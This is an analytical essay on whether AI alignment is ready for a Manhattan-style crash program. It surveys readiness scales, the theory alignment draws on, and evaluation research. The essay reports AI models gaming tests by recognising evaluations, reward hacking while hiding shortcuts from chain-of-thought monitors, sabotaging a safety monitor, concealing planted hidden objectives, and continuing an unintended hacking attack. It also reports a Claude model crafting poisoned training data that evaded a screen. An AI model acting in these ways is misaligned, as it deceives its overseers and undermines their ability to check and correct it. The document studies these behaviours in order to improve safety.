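Engineers have proposed supplementary measures to address this problem. GAO describes one, the Research and Development Degree of Difficulty, which rates from 1 (easiest) to 5 how hard it is to reach the desired level. Another, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, requires people to list the work needed to reach the next level and estimate its cost, how long it will take and the chance that it can't be done at all.

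The last of these estimates is the one a government considering a crash program needs most, but it is also the hardest to make. The chemists who promised synthetic penicillin within months would probably have underestimated the task's difficulty. A difficulty score would at least have given others a specific estimate to challenge, though it wouldn't have given the chemists the knowledge they lacked.

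Assessors can assign levels that are too high. A program manager may need an impressive new technology to win funding, and a company may exaggerate its progress before a contract is awarded. GAO therefore wants outside reviewers and written evidence. Outside reviewers are harder to find in a young field, where most people able to judge a technique may also be working on it or hoping for money from the same program.

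Most of the newer readiness scales deal with what happens after the technology works. The Defense Department has one for manufacturing, and others for how well components fit together. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes a framework that combines five scales, including two new ones meant to keep researchers from losing sight of the troops who will use their work. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), from a nonprofit that does research for the U.S. government, gives the question behind each:

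- Has the technology worked under mission conditions?
- Can manufacturers produce it at the right cost, scale and speed?
- Have buyers committed to it?
- Does it meet an approved and funded need?
- Are troops willing and able to use it?

In August 2025 the Defense Department also adopted a scale for human readiness (Department of Defense, *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025). Such scales are useful to someone buying equipment, but high ratings on all of them wouldn't establish that anyone understood why the technology worked or when it would stop working, which is a particular concern with AI.

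### Readiness scales for AI systems

An AI system can pass a realistic test and then fail when conditions change slightly. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of target-recognition software that works in clear weather and fails in fog. A mechanical part usually fails in ways engineers can predict and repeat, so a few good demonstrations reveal a lot about it. A machine-learning system might reach technology readiness level 7 and still make serious mistakes on inputs unlike its training data.

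Browne works for the U.S. Air Force and Bailey for the National Intelligence University. They propose keeping the idea of staged readiness, but requiring military AI systems to meet a minimum standard on each of five criteria:

- **Alignment.** The system does what its commanders intend and stays within their orders, even in unfamiliar situations.
- **Justified confidence.** Tests under many different conditions show how reliable it is and how it fails.
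- **Governance.** People are accountable for the system, monitor it after deployment and can shut it off.
- **Data readiness.** The data used to train and test it suit the mission.
- **Human readiness.** Its users know its limits, and trust it neither too much nor too little.

The system has to pass every criterion, so high accuracy can't make up for poor alignment. Under the proposal, a system can also lose its readiness, since a model may change when its developers retrain it. Testing would be expensive. Browne and Bailey think a safety-critical system might need thousands of simulated missions, while a physical system might need only a few test conditions.

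The framework is for narrow systems, such as image recognition and route planning, and Browne and Bailey explicitly exclude artificial general intelligence. It also rates a particular system shortly before use. A government could use it to decide whether to deploy an AI targeting assistant, but not to judge whether alignment researchers know enough to begin a program with a deadline.

Alignment is the hardest of the five criteria to measure. Browne and Bailey suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing shows that it never violates certain constraints, though they concede that complete assurance is arguably impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might well have met that standard in 2025 just by recognizing when it was being tested.

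## What existing science could a crash alignment program draw on?

A crash alignment program that started in late 2026 would inherit several techniques that work fairly well on today's AI models, but far less theory to explain why they work or predict when they will stop working. Researchers in other fields developed some of that theory decades before anyone tried to align an AI system.

### What alignment has borrowed

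| Import | Date | Original purpose | Use in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | 1952 | Ranking things that judges compare two at a time, such as food samples | Turning people's preferences into scores |
| Learning theory | 1971 and 1984 | Understanding when a machine can generalize from examples | Estimating how a model will behave on new inputs |
| Public-key cryptography | 1976 | Letting people communicate secretly without first sharing a key | An example of how to define safety; proofs about hidden behavior |
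| Interactive proofs | 1985 | Understanding what a weak checker can learn from a powerful prover it doesn't trust | AI debate |
| Sparse coding | 1996 | Explaining how the brain represents images | Breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts |

Preference training, the most widely used alignment technique, relies on the oldest item in the table. People choose the better of two answers from a model. A second AI model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits these choices. Developers then train the original model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much, as *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes.

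The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that connects the scores to the choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 1 / 1.37, so it predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. A gap of two points raises the figure to 88 percent, and equal scores give 50 percent. To train the reward model, developers adjust its scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

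The formula doesn't account for why people chose an answer. If 73 percent prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer scores one point higher. Reward models tend to favor fluent answers, according to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*.

Bradley and Terry's research was practical, since they wanted to analyze experiments such as taste tests. An alignment program could also have managed without their formula. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had derived the same one in the 1920s to rank chess players, which suggests that anyone who needed it could have found it.

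Interactive proofs are closer to the classic story of undirected research. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described a checker with little time questioning a prover that has unlimited computing power but may lie. Theorists later showed that the checker, by asking the right questions, can confirm answers to problems it could never solve alone. A person overseeing an AI system that knows more than they do is in a similar position. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, and used the same branch of mathematics to argue that the judge could settle much harder questions this way. Their argument assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no systematic mistakes, but human judges do make them.

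Researchers have tested sparse coding more thoroughly. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a computer program to represent photographs of nature using only a few active components at a time. The components it learned resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Interpretability researchers later applied the idea to language models using sparse autoencoders, which were only partly successful and disappointed Nanda's team at Google DeepMind.

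Learning theory offers guarantees that a model which does well on enough examples will also do well on new ones from the same source. Alignment researchers worry mostly about situations that were missing from the training data or are too rare for tests to catch. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in a million. A developer who tests it in 100,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a billion conversations with the public would produce about 1,000 failures.

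Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, generalizes this problem. He finds that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable" when the range of tasks is large and the number of samples is limited. He concludes that overseers should concentrate on the situations where safety matters most, because they can't cover everything evenly.

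### Proofs of what nobody can do

Much of the recent theory written for alignment is about limits. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) open *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* with a familiar trick. When they asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. When they posed as the likely victim and asked what the coworker might try, it gave a list that a bully could use just as well.

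They wanted to know whether a cleverer answer could help only the victim. In their mathematical model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and an AI with far more computing power gives advice. The attacker can solve any problem the defender can. They prove that three things can't all be true:

1. The AI always tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
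2. In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
3. The AI gives both players the same advice because it can't tell them apart.

The proof works because, in almost all games of this kind, someone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. Computer scientists believe this is a much easier kind of problem than finding either strategy from scratch.

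A second model in the same paper is about information instead of computing power. Treasure lies in one of two places, and a defender and an attacker each pick one to search. If only one of them picks the right place, that player keeps all the treasure. Otherwise they split it. Without advice from the AI, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, her average share rises to three-quarters, because the attacker still guesses right half the time. If it tells both, her share returns to half.

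Developers can avoid the result by changing one of its assumptions, for example by finding a way to recognize who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues also describe games in which an AI that reveals only part of what it knows can help the defender without helping the attacker.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that, under standard assumptions, nobody can formally certify that a system is aligned on every input. The time needed to check a simple neural network may grow too fast with its size to be practical, and no general procedure exists for checking a system powerful enough to run any computer program.

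Cryptographers have proved something similar about backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger sets off. In 2022 Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would detect. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that no test could detect, even with unlimited computing power. Both results are about backdoors designed to be undetectable, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them.

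These proofs mostly concern worst cases. Even Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A crash program could use the proofs to avoid funding a search for a universal certificate of safety, but they wouldn't show what to build. William Michael assessed the lunar lander with an old textbook and some arithmetic, but no alignment researcher can yet do the same for a method of training AI.

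### What anyone can predict before training a model

AI companies can accurately predict a new language model's average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. These regularities, called scaling laws, help companies decide how to spend their computing budgets, but companies can learn little from a low error about whether a model will deceive people.

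In 2025, researchers unexpectedly discovered one of the most important regularities in how AI models misbehave. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on computer code with security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the same effect under a wide range of other conditions in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

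*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It compares a model's internal pattern for being bad in general with the pattern for being bad only at the task in the training data. A model can learn either, but the general pattern fits the data better and survives disturbances better, which helps explain why training tends to produce it. This is theory on a small scale, because it accounts for a known fact and gives developers something specific to look for inside a model.

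Measuring the effect is harder than producing it. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026; hereafter *Position*) reports on models that its researchers fine-tuned on harmless but odd preferences.

One dataset was about aesthetic preferences and the other was scatological. The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions 150 times, and had another AI model grade the answers. Among the coherent answers, 5.9 percent were misaligned for the first dataset and 4.5 percent for the second. Other researchers had reported about 4 percent after training on deliberately bad code. A rate of about 5 percent may therefore mean that the model learned something malicious from the data, or only that the data was strange.

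*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes the related criticism that reported rates of misalignment depend on the dataset, the model and the training setup. It proposes a standard test that compares each model with one trained on matching harmless data and distinguishes misalignment from loss of ability.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt at prediction. It introduces more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given kind of failure, such as deception or flattery, clearly more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Leading AI models did little better than guessing when they simply read a sample of the data and gave a probability.

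Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the problem. An AI auditor read the dataset and scored how strongly and how broadly it pushed toward misbehavior. A simple statistical formula then combined those scores with how common the failure usually was and how prone the model already was to it. They fitted the system to the weaker models, then tested it on the five most capable ones and on datasets not used in the fitting. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it didn't, the system gave the first a higher probability about 80 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the best AI model without this help scored 65 percent.

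More measurements like this would be useful to a crash program. But the strongest models tested, such as GPT-4.1, were well behind the best models of late 2026, and the researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions. They also studied only fine-tuning on example answers, whereas developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

### Four techniques and how well they work

Preference training is part of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents search for post-training methods to reduce ten common alignment failures. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and it beat ideas from experienced human researchers. It also made the model safer in Petri, an audit that uses long simulated conversations. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real misbehavior. Its researchers didn't test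 whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would most need to know.

Fully trained models still misbehave under close testing. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations that summer on leading models from six developers and found cases of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring other AI systems. More training against the same reward model doesn't always help. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimization first improved the results and then made them worse.

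The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still the best practical argument for interpretability, because without access to the model's internal activity, researchers would have had trouble finding out how much its good behavior depended on recognizing tests. Newer tools are meant to make that activity easier to read. Anthropic has trained some language models to answer questions about their own internal activity in ordinary language, and others to report behaviors they picked up during fine-tuning. A fluent explanation can still be wrong. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials, names interpretations that assume the wrong structure as one of the field's current problems.

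Researchers can test such tools by deliberately misaligning a model and seeing whether other people can detect it. In March 2025 Anthropic described a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four teams that investigated it identified the objective, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with different hidden behaviors, so that researchers can compare auditing methods.

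In January 2026 Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on models it had trained to sabotage the company. When asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, one model disabled the monitor's ability to detect misalignment. The audit caught the models, but Anthropic says the main limitation is that the sabotage was overt. A model that quietly did slightly worse work on safety research would be much harder to catch.

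The fourth technique, screening training data, is meant to prevent misalignment. It works well on openly harmful data. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), two AI screens flagged 76 and 96 percent of bad medical advice, and 97 and 99 percent of risky financial advice. The same screens flagged at most 2.25 percent of any dataset built around false facts, although one version of those datasets misaligned the models trained on it. The harmful and harmless versions differed in wording, but the wording gave no indication of which one to remove.

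In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a screen similar to the ones Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude had unlimited attempts against the screen and eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the misbehavior in fiction and role-play. The result shows that a harmful dataset can pass inspection because nobody knows what to check it for. It doesn't mean that Anthropic's released models are compromised, since the experiment favored Claude by design and Anthropic has other defenses.

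Forecasts may eventually help with this. When Chen and colleagues removed the examples their system had flagged from a real training dataset, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in open-ended conversations over models trained on all the data.

### Readiness now and later

The ratings below are rough estimates on the nine-level technology readiness scale, and a reviewer could reasonably move most of them by a level or two.

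| Technique | Today's models | Much more capable models | Main reason for the lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 9 | 3 | People will find it harder to judge the answers |
| Interpretability | 6 | 2 or 3 | The same internal patterns may not mean the same thing |
| Tests on deliberately misaligned models | 6 | 3 | Planted faults may not resemble faults that arise by themselves |
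| Screening of training data | 8 for openly harmful data, 3 for data that looks harmless | 2 | Nobody knows in general which harmless-looking data is dangerous |

Preference training gets a 9 because developers use it in products every day to make models helpful and polite. It would deserve a much lower rating as a way to make models trustworthy when nobody can check their work.

The low ratings in the third column are partly unavoidable, because nobody can try a technique on a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can only use stand-ins, such as a weak model supervising a stronger one in place of a person supervising a machine smarter than people.

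The Manhattan Project had the same difficulty with reactor-made plutonium, which nobody could test until a reactor had made some. Its physicists discovered in the laboratory that this plutonium wouldn't work in the planned bomb design, and they had a year left to find another. An alignment program might not discover that a technique had stopped working until a capable model was already in use.

### Who could do the work

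By one estimate, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Not all of them worked on alignment. Another 500 or so people worked on policy and other non-technical parts of the field.

This is a small group by the standards of a crash program, but the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started with far fewer people. It could grow quickly because physicists from other specialties already had most of the skills it needed. Machine-learning engineers today also have most of the skills needed for alignment experiments, which use much the same tools as other AI research. But alignment organizations already struggle to take on promising newcomers because they have too few senior researchers to supervise them, and a sudden increase in funding wouldn't produce more supervisors for several years.

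### Two ways to read the ledger

| Part of the stock | From undirected research | From practical work with other aims | From work on alignment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Interactive proofs, sparse coding, much of learning theory | Paired comparison, parts of cryptography | Proofs about limits; a partial account of emergent misalignment | An explanation of which goals a given kind of training will produce |
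| Measurements | Very little | Scaling laws | Rates of misbehavior; early forecasts | Regularities that hold for much stronger models |
| Working techniques | Very little directly | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Preference training of language models, audits, data screening | Ways to detect subtle misbehavior |
| Trained people | Mathematicians and computer scientists | Machine-learning engineers | Several hundred researchers | Experienced supervisors |

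Undirected research supplied a good part of the theory, but most of the techniques came from people trying to make AI systems useful or safe. Funders who want to expand this body of knowledge quickly therefore have some reason to support mission-directed work, including basic research.

Anthropic's researchers come closest to the view that the existing tools are enough to start with. In summarizing *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from April 2025, Anthropic claims that even without solving alignment, "we can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment". Nanda's team at Google DeepMind similarly prefers to work on today's models with whatever methods help. The F-1's engineers and the doctors who treated childhood leukemia managed without a full theory, which gives this view some support. Alignment researchers also have methods that partly work, but they can quickly check improvements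 only for misbehavior that shows up in a test.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has worked on alignment for more than 20 years, thinks the field lacks the understanding it needs. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. MIRI also says that alignment is "not on track to be solved" in time. MIRI's lack of success so far is only weak evidence that the theory is hard to find, because it was a small group with few resources for most of that period. Leo Szilard also failed to find an element that would sustain a chain reaction, although one existed.

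Großmann doubts that any theory could settle the matter. He thinks safety depends on how AI systems, people and institutions affect one another, so it will need continual work rather than a one-time solution.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, agrees that the field lacks foundations but is trying to build them. Its founders are Goldwasser, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They want AI systems that are safe by design, meaning researchers specify a safety property in advance and then build a mechanism that provably has it under stated assumptions. They argue that testing can find failures but can't establish that important kinds of failure are absent.

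They take cryptography as their example. People once designed codes by trial and error and patched them when somebody broke them. Modern cryptography began when researchers wrote exact definitions of security and invented methods that met them. Some of those methods have withstood decades of attack and enormous increases in computing power. The field also moved quickly, as researchers published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976 and had a practical system by 1977.

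The comparison with cryptography makes alignment look easier than it is, because cryptographers could choose to build on simple mathematical problems, such as finding the factors of a very large number, while AI developers have huge networks whose behavior emerged from training. RESI hopes to get around this by designing new mechanisms and architectures for future systems, but AI companies would have to adopt these designs, and may not if the changes make models less useful. The institute says its approach "has to be" fast enough. It points to how quickly modern cryptography developed and to help from AI tools, and says definitions and partial results could improve current systems along the way.

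## Is alignment a goal definite enough for a crash program?

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed each had a criterion for success that nearly everyone would accept. In July 1945, scientists set off a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. Afterward, Martin and Halina write, "everyone at the Manhattan Project knew that they'd succeeded." Kennedy had asked NASA to land a man on the Moon and bring him back by the end of the 1960s, and anyone with a television could see whether it had done so.

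The vaccine makers had a numerical target, which the FDA announced in June 2020, before the final trials began: it would expect a vaccine to prevent at least half of COVID-19 cases. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people who had received a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 who had received the vaccine. The two groups were about the same size, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent.

Alignment researchers have no agreed test of this kind, and Martin and Halina noticed the same lack in AI generally. Building the bomb was complicated, they say, but the question was clear, because physicists knew that enough of the right material in a small enough space would explode. People who want to build AGI don't agree on how they would recognize it. Martin and Halina accept that a system for one task, such as playing chess, usually has a clear standard of success, but comparing the bomb with that system is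 different from comparing it with AI as a whole.

### Five assumptions about "solving" alignment

In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, the philosophers Friederich and Dung (2026) argue that people who talk of solving alignment often assume one or more of five things: that it is binary, that it is a natural kind, that it is mainly a technical problem, that it is realistically achievable, and that researchers can clearly operationalize it, meaning make it measurable. Any of these may be false. Friederich and Dung fear that these assumptions push society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible.

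MIRI, as Großmann points out, wants all AI development to stop until somebody solves the alignment problem. But a company that believed it had the solution could read even that position as permission to go ahead.

People either reach a binary goal, such as a Moon landing, or they don't. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an online essay, compares solving alignment to writing a single paper that would settle geopolitics or make a marriage happy forever. AI systems, people and their circumstances will all keep changing, so somebody will have to keep correcting the relationship between people and AI. A commenter replied that a system good at managing that process would itself be the solution. That is coherent, but someone would still have to build and check that system.

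A better reply is that crash programs can handle matters of degree. A vaccine's efficacy can be anything up to 100 percent, but the FDA turned it into a pass-or-fail criterion by choosing a threshold. Immunity to COVID-19 faded and the virus changed, so people got boosters, but few concluded that Warp Speed had failed. Alignment researchers could also choose a threshold if they had the right thing to measure.

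A natural kind is a category that exists whether or not anyone has named it, such as gold. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find at least three ideals behind the word "alignment":

| Ideal | What people want to align | What they want to align it with |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | An AI system's behavior on particular tasks | What its developers intend |
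| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | An outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very powerful future systems | Goals that don't lead to a takeover |

These ideals can conflict. If researchers find a way to make chatbots invent fewer facts, the chatbots become more reliable and spread less misinformation. But they also become more competent, and someone worried about takeover might object unless the change came with safeguards, because competence makes a system with bad goals more dangerous. Grietzer (2024), in *the problem with the word alignment*, had earlier complained that the word causes bias and confusion, but that essay drew on Jha's notes, so it isn't independent support.

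Nixon's war on cancer had a similar problem, since it treated a hundred or more diseases as one. But a goal can be definite without corresponding to a natural category. Apollo's goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him by 1970 was definite in this way. A government could decide to fund only work on avoiding AI takeover, as long as it said so.

Alignment may not be a mainly technical problem. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, argues that even experimental work on alignment depends heavily on values, and that researchers manage this badly. Großmann's paper gives the example of researchers who removed gender bias from a system's word associations. They broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge for themselves which link was a stereotype, because they couldn't determine it mathematically.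 Some philosophers propose aligning AI with principles that a fair process produces, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but replies that people must then agree on what makes a process fair.

Many failures, though, would be objectionable by almost anyone's values, without any need for a theory of fair process. Großmann cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents kept taking part in the attack after noting that it was outside what people had intended. One of them wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

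The bomb's designers also met their technical goal without settling the moral question. Martin and Halina recall that physicists in Chicago urged the government in the Franck Report not to use the bomb as a weapon, and that the government used it anyway. An alignment program could have the same limited success if it made AI systems obey whoever controls them.

Großmann also doubts that anyone can achieve alignment in general, citing among other results a 2021 proof that no procedure can always determine whether a sufficiently powerful program's next action will cause harm. AI systems may also change the standard by which people judge them, if people who use AI every day gradually come to accept more independence in these systems.

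Proofs of this sort rule out a method that works for every possible program, but engineers can still check the software of a particular airplane. A crash program also doesn't need certainty that its goal is achievable. Physicists didn't have that certainty in June 1940, but they could say exactly what a chain reaction would look like.

The assumption about measurement matters most for a crash program, because without a measure officials can't tell when to stop. Großmann wants researchers to set the standard for alignment beforehand rather than judge by results, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. In Großmann's example, an imaginary AI system invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time would reasonably have called that system aligned. If transformers later caused a disaster, anyone judging by results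 would have to change the verdict, though nothing about the system had changed.

OpenAI and METR have moved in this direction by treating unauthorized or deceptive behavior as misalignment whether or not it does harm. Researchers can count instances of such behavior, but only the ones they observe.

### Testing for something that must never happen

One explosion is enough to show that a bomb design works, but an AI model that has been harmless in every conversation so far could still do something terrible. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem".

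Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if *n* independent tests produce no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. In Warp Speed's largest trials, about 22,000 people received the vaccine, so the trials could easily miss any side effect rarer than roughly 1 in 7,000 (3/22,000). Janssen's vaccine turned out to cause dangerous blood clots in a few people per million. Doctors recognized the problem only after Americans had received nearly seven million doses, and regulators later restricted the vaccine's use.

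Regulators could learn this way because each case harmed one person and they could withdraw the vaccine. Navaie argues that researchers can't ethically test an AI system to the point of failure if that failure could harm all of civilization.

Commercial aviation shows how engineers deal with failures too rare to observe. Designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Demonstrating that by flying alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for one airplane. Designers instead test the parts, often until they break, and calculate how failures could combine. Navaie doesn't propose the same number for alignment, because nobody has long failure records for advanced AI or a reliable list of the ways it can fail.

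Alignment researchers therefore use proxies. They offer a model chances to cheat in simulations, count how often it refuses dangerous requests, and read the reasoning it writes before answering. But a model may behave well because it is being tested. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which models refused more harmful requests in safety tests after researchers trained them on texts about how such tests work. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes an increase in what the organization calls "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people grade or oversee it. The increase appeared in alignment tests, ability tests and even games.

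Bronson Schoen, who works on alignment at Apollo Research, suspects that current models mostly seek high scores rather than secretly pursuing a lasting goal. But in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Schoen warns that a model with such a goal could behave in exactly the same way. If that's right, researchers can't tell the two apart by running more tests of behavior.

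### What training on written reasoning did at Google

Written reasoning has been one of the more useful proxies, because models often describe a shortcut before taking it. In October 2026 Google published a case in which training spoiled this evidence by putting direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model increasingly took shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, without mentioning them.

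The case was a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61 percent |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | Up 26 percent |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent |

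If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number rose in step with the signs of them, it would be taking 126 by the end. The ones it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the ones it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Although the total had grown by a quarter, a supervisor who counted the shortcuts the model mentioned would report a 10 percent improvement, and one who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would report one of 61 percent.

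Google compared this with a similar run in which it hid the reasoning so that training couldn't put direct pressure on it. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. The pressure therefore probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the first run, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

Google found the discrepancy because it had a second measure, the solutions themselves. It would have been much harder to find if the misbehavior had left no trace there. Anthropic has also trained on models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these cases may have left people with a misleading picture of how well current models behave, though it adds that Anthropic's own risk report doesn't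 rely much on written reasoning.

A crash program would put its researchers under heavy pressure to improve whatever number its sponsors watched. In the vaccine trials that pressure did little harm. Neither the volunteers nor the doctors diagnosing them were supposed to know who had received the vaccine, so the surest way for a company to get a better number was to prevent more illness. An alignment program would need measures that are equally hard to improve without making AI systems better aligned.

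### Goals that someone can check

Researchers can partly solve the measurement problem by creating a fault themselves, so that somebody knows the right answer. Anthropic did this in the auditing experiment it published in March 2025. One group trained a language model on invented documents claiming that reward models had certain flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The group then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal its aim. The model also began exploiting flaws it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just a set of habits.

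Four other teams had three days to discover the aim, and only the one without access to the model's internals and training data failed.

The experiment showed that people with good access can uncover an aim that a model has learned to hide. The result was also as easy to judge as that of a bomb test, since each team either named the aim or didn't. A crash program could set a goal based on this. For example, it might require independent auditors to find nine in ten planted aims within a week, in models as capable as the best on the market, while rarely reporting a hidden aim in a model that had none. Engineers could work toward that through repeated trials, as Apollo's engineers did when they set off bombs in the F-1 engine.

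In the engine, a wave started by a bomb spun around the chamber much like one that started by itself, so an engine that recovered from the first would probably recover from the second. But nobody knows whether a planted aim resembles one that arises by accident in training. Anthropic's planted aim could be stated in a sentence, the teams could search the documents it came from, and they knew there was something to find. An accidental aim might be vaguer, have no document as its source, and arise in a model that nobody had reason to suspect.

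A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a hidden aim, and auditors never accuse an innocent model. If auditors catch 75 percent of hidden aims, the chance that a model has one after a clean audit is

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) = 5.9 percent

If auditors catch 75 percent of planted aims but only 25 percent of accidental ones, the chance that a model has a hidden aim after an audit finds none is still 15.8 percent, so officials have learned very little. Three successes in four attempts on one model are too few to establish even the rate for planted aims. But if an audit does find a hidden aim in a real model, that is strong evidence regardless of what the auditors practiced on.

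The program would also need an independent referee. The FDA filled this role for the vaccines, but alignment research has little tradition of outside checking. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their own limitations and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small, and one person did all the coding. Still, the lack of outside checking would matter more in a program with a deadline, because its leaders would have every reason to want a passing result. The referee would have to keep its planted faults secret and replace them often, or developers could train models and auditors on the answers.

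Jha and colleagues want researchers to say when they are measuring a proxy rather than alignment itself. A government that met the auditing goal would have an incentive to obscure that difference. If it announced that it had solved alignment when auditors had only learned to find planted aims, companies might deploy systems too early, as Friederich and Dung fear.

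## What crash programs for alignment have been proposed or tried?

Most calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI" are calls to build powerful AI sooner. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Such a program would make alignment more urgent but might not fund it.

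OpenAI has come closest to running a crash program for alignment. In 2023 it gave a team four years to solve the problem, but disbanded the team after ten months.

### Racing to AGI, with or without a brake

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the aim of American leadership but would model the program on Apollo. They argue that a secret, military-led project would make people distrust AI, much as the association with nuclear weapons turned them against nuclear power. They also argue that AGI, unlike a bomb, would have many uses, so a country would gain most by spreading it through its whole economy. Research on safety and security is one of their program's seven parts, alongside others such as education, energy, data and diplomacy with China.

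This version keeps Apollo's openness but drops the single goal and deadline that made Apollo a crash program. Nobody could say when a program to spread AI through schools, hospitals and small businesses had succeeded.

Hastings-Woodhouse works out how the government might build AGI without disaster, but takes no position on whether it should. The project's leaders would keep assessing how hard alignment is and whether they were on track to solve it, and would stay ready to give up on building AGI quickly. A board with legal authority from Congress could refuse to let them train the next model. Each approach to alignment would get its own team, since nobody knows which will work. But a government would probably start such a project because it feared losing a race, and it would then have to stop based on measurements that researchers can't yet make well.

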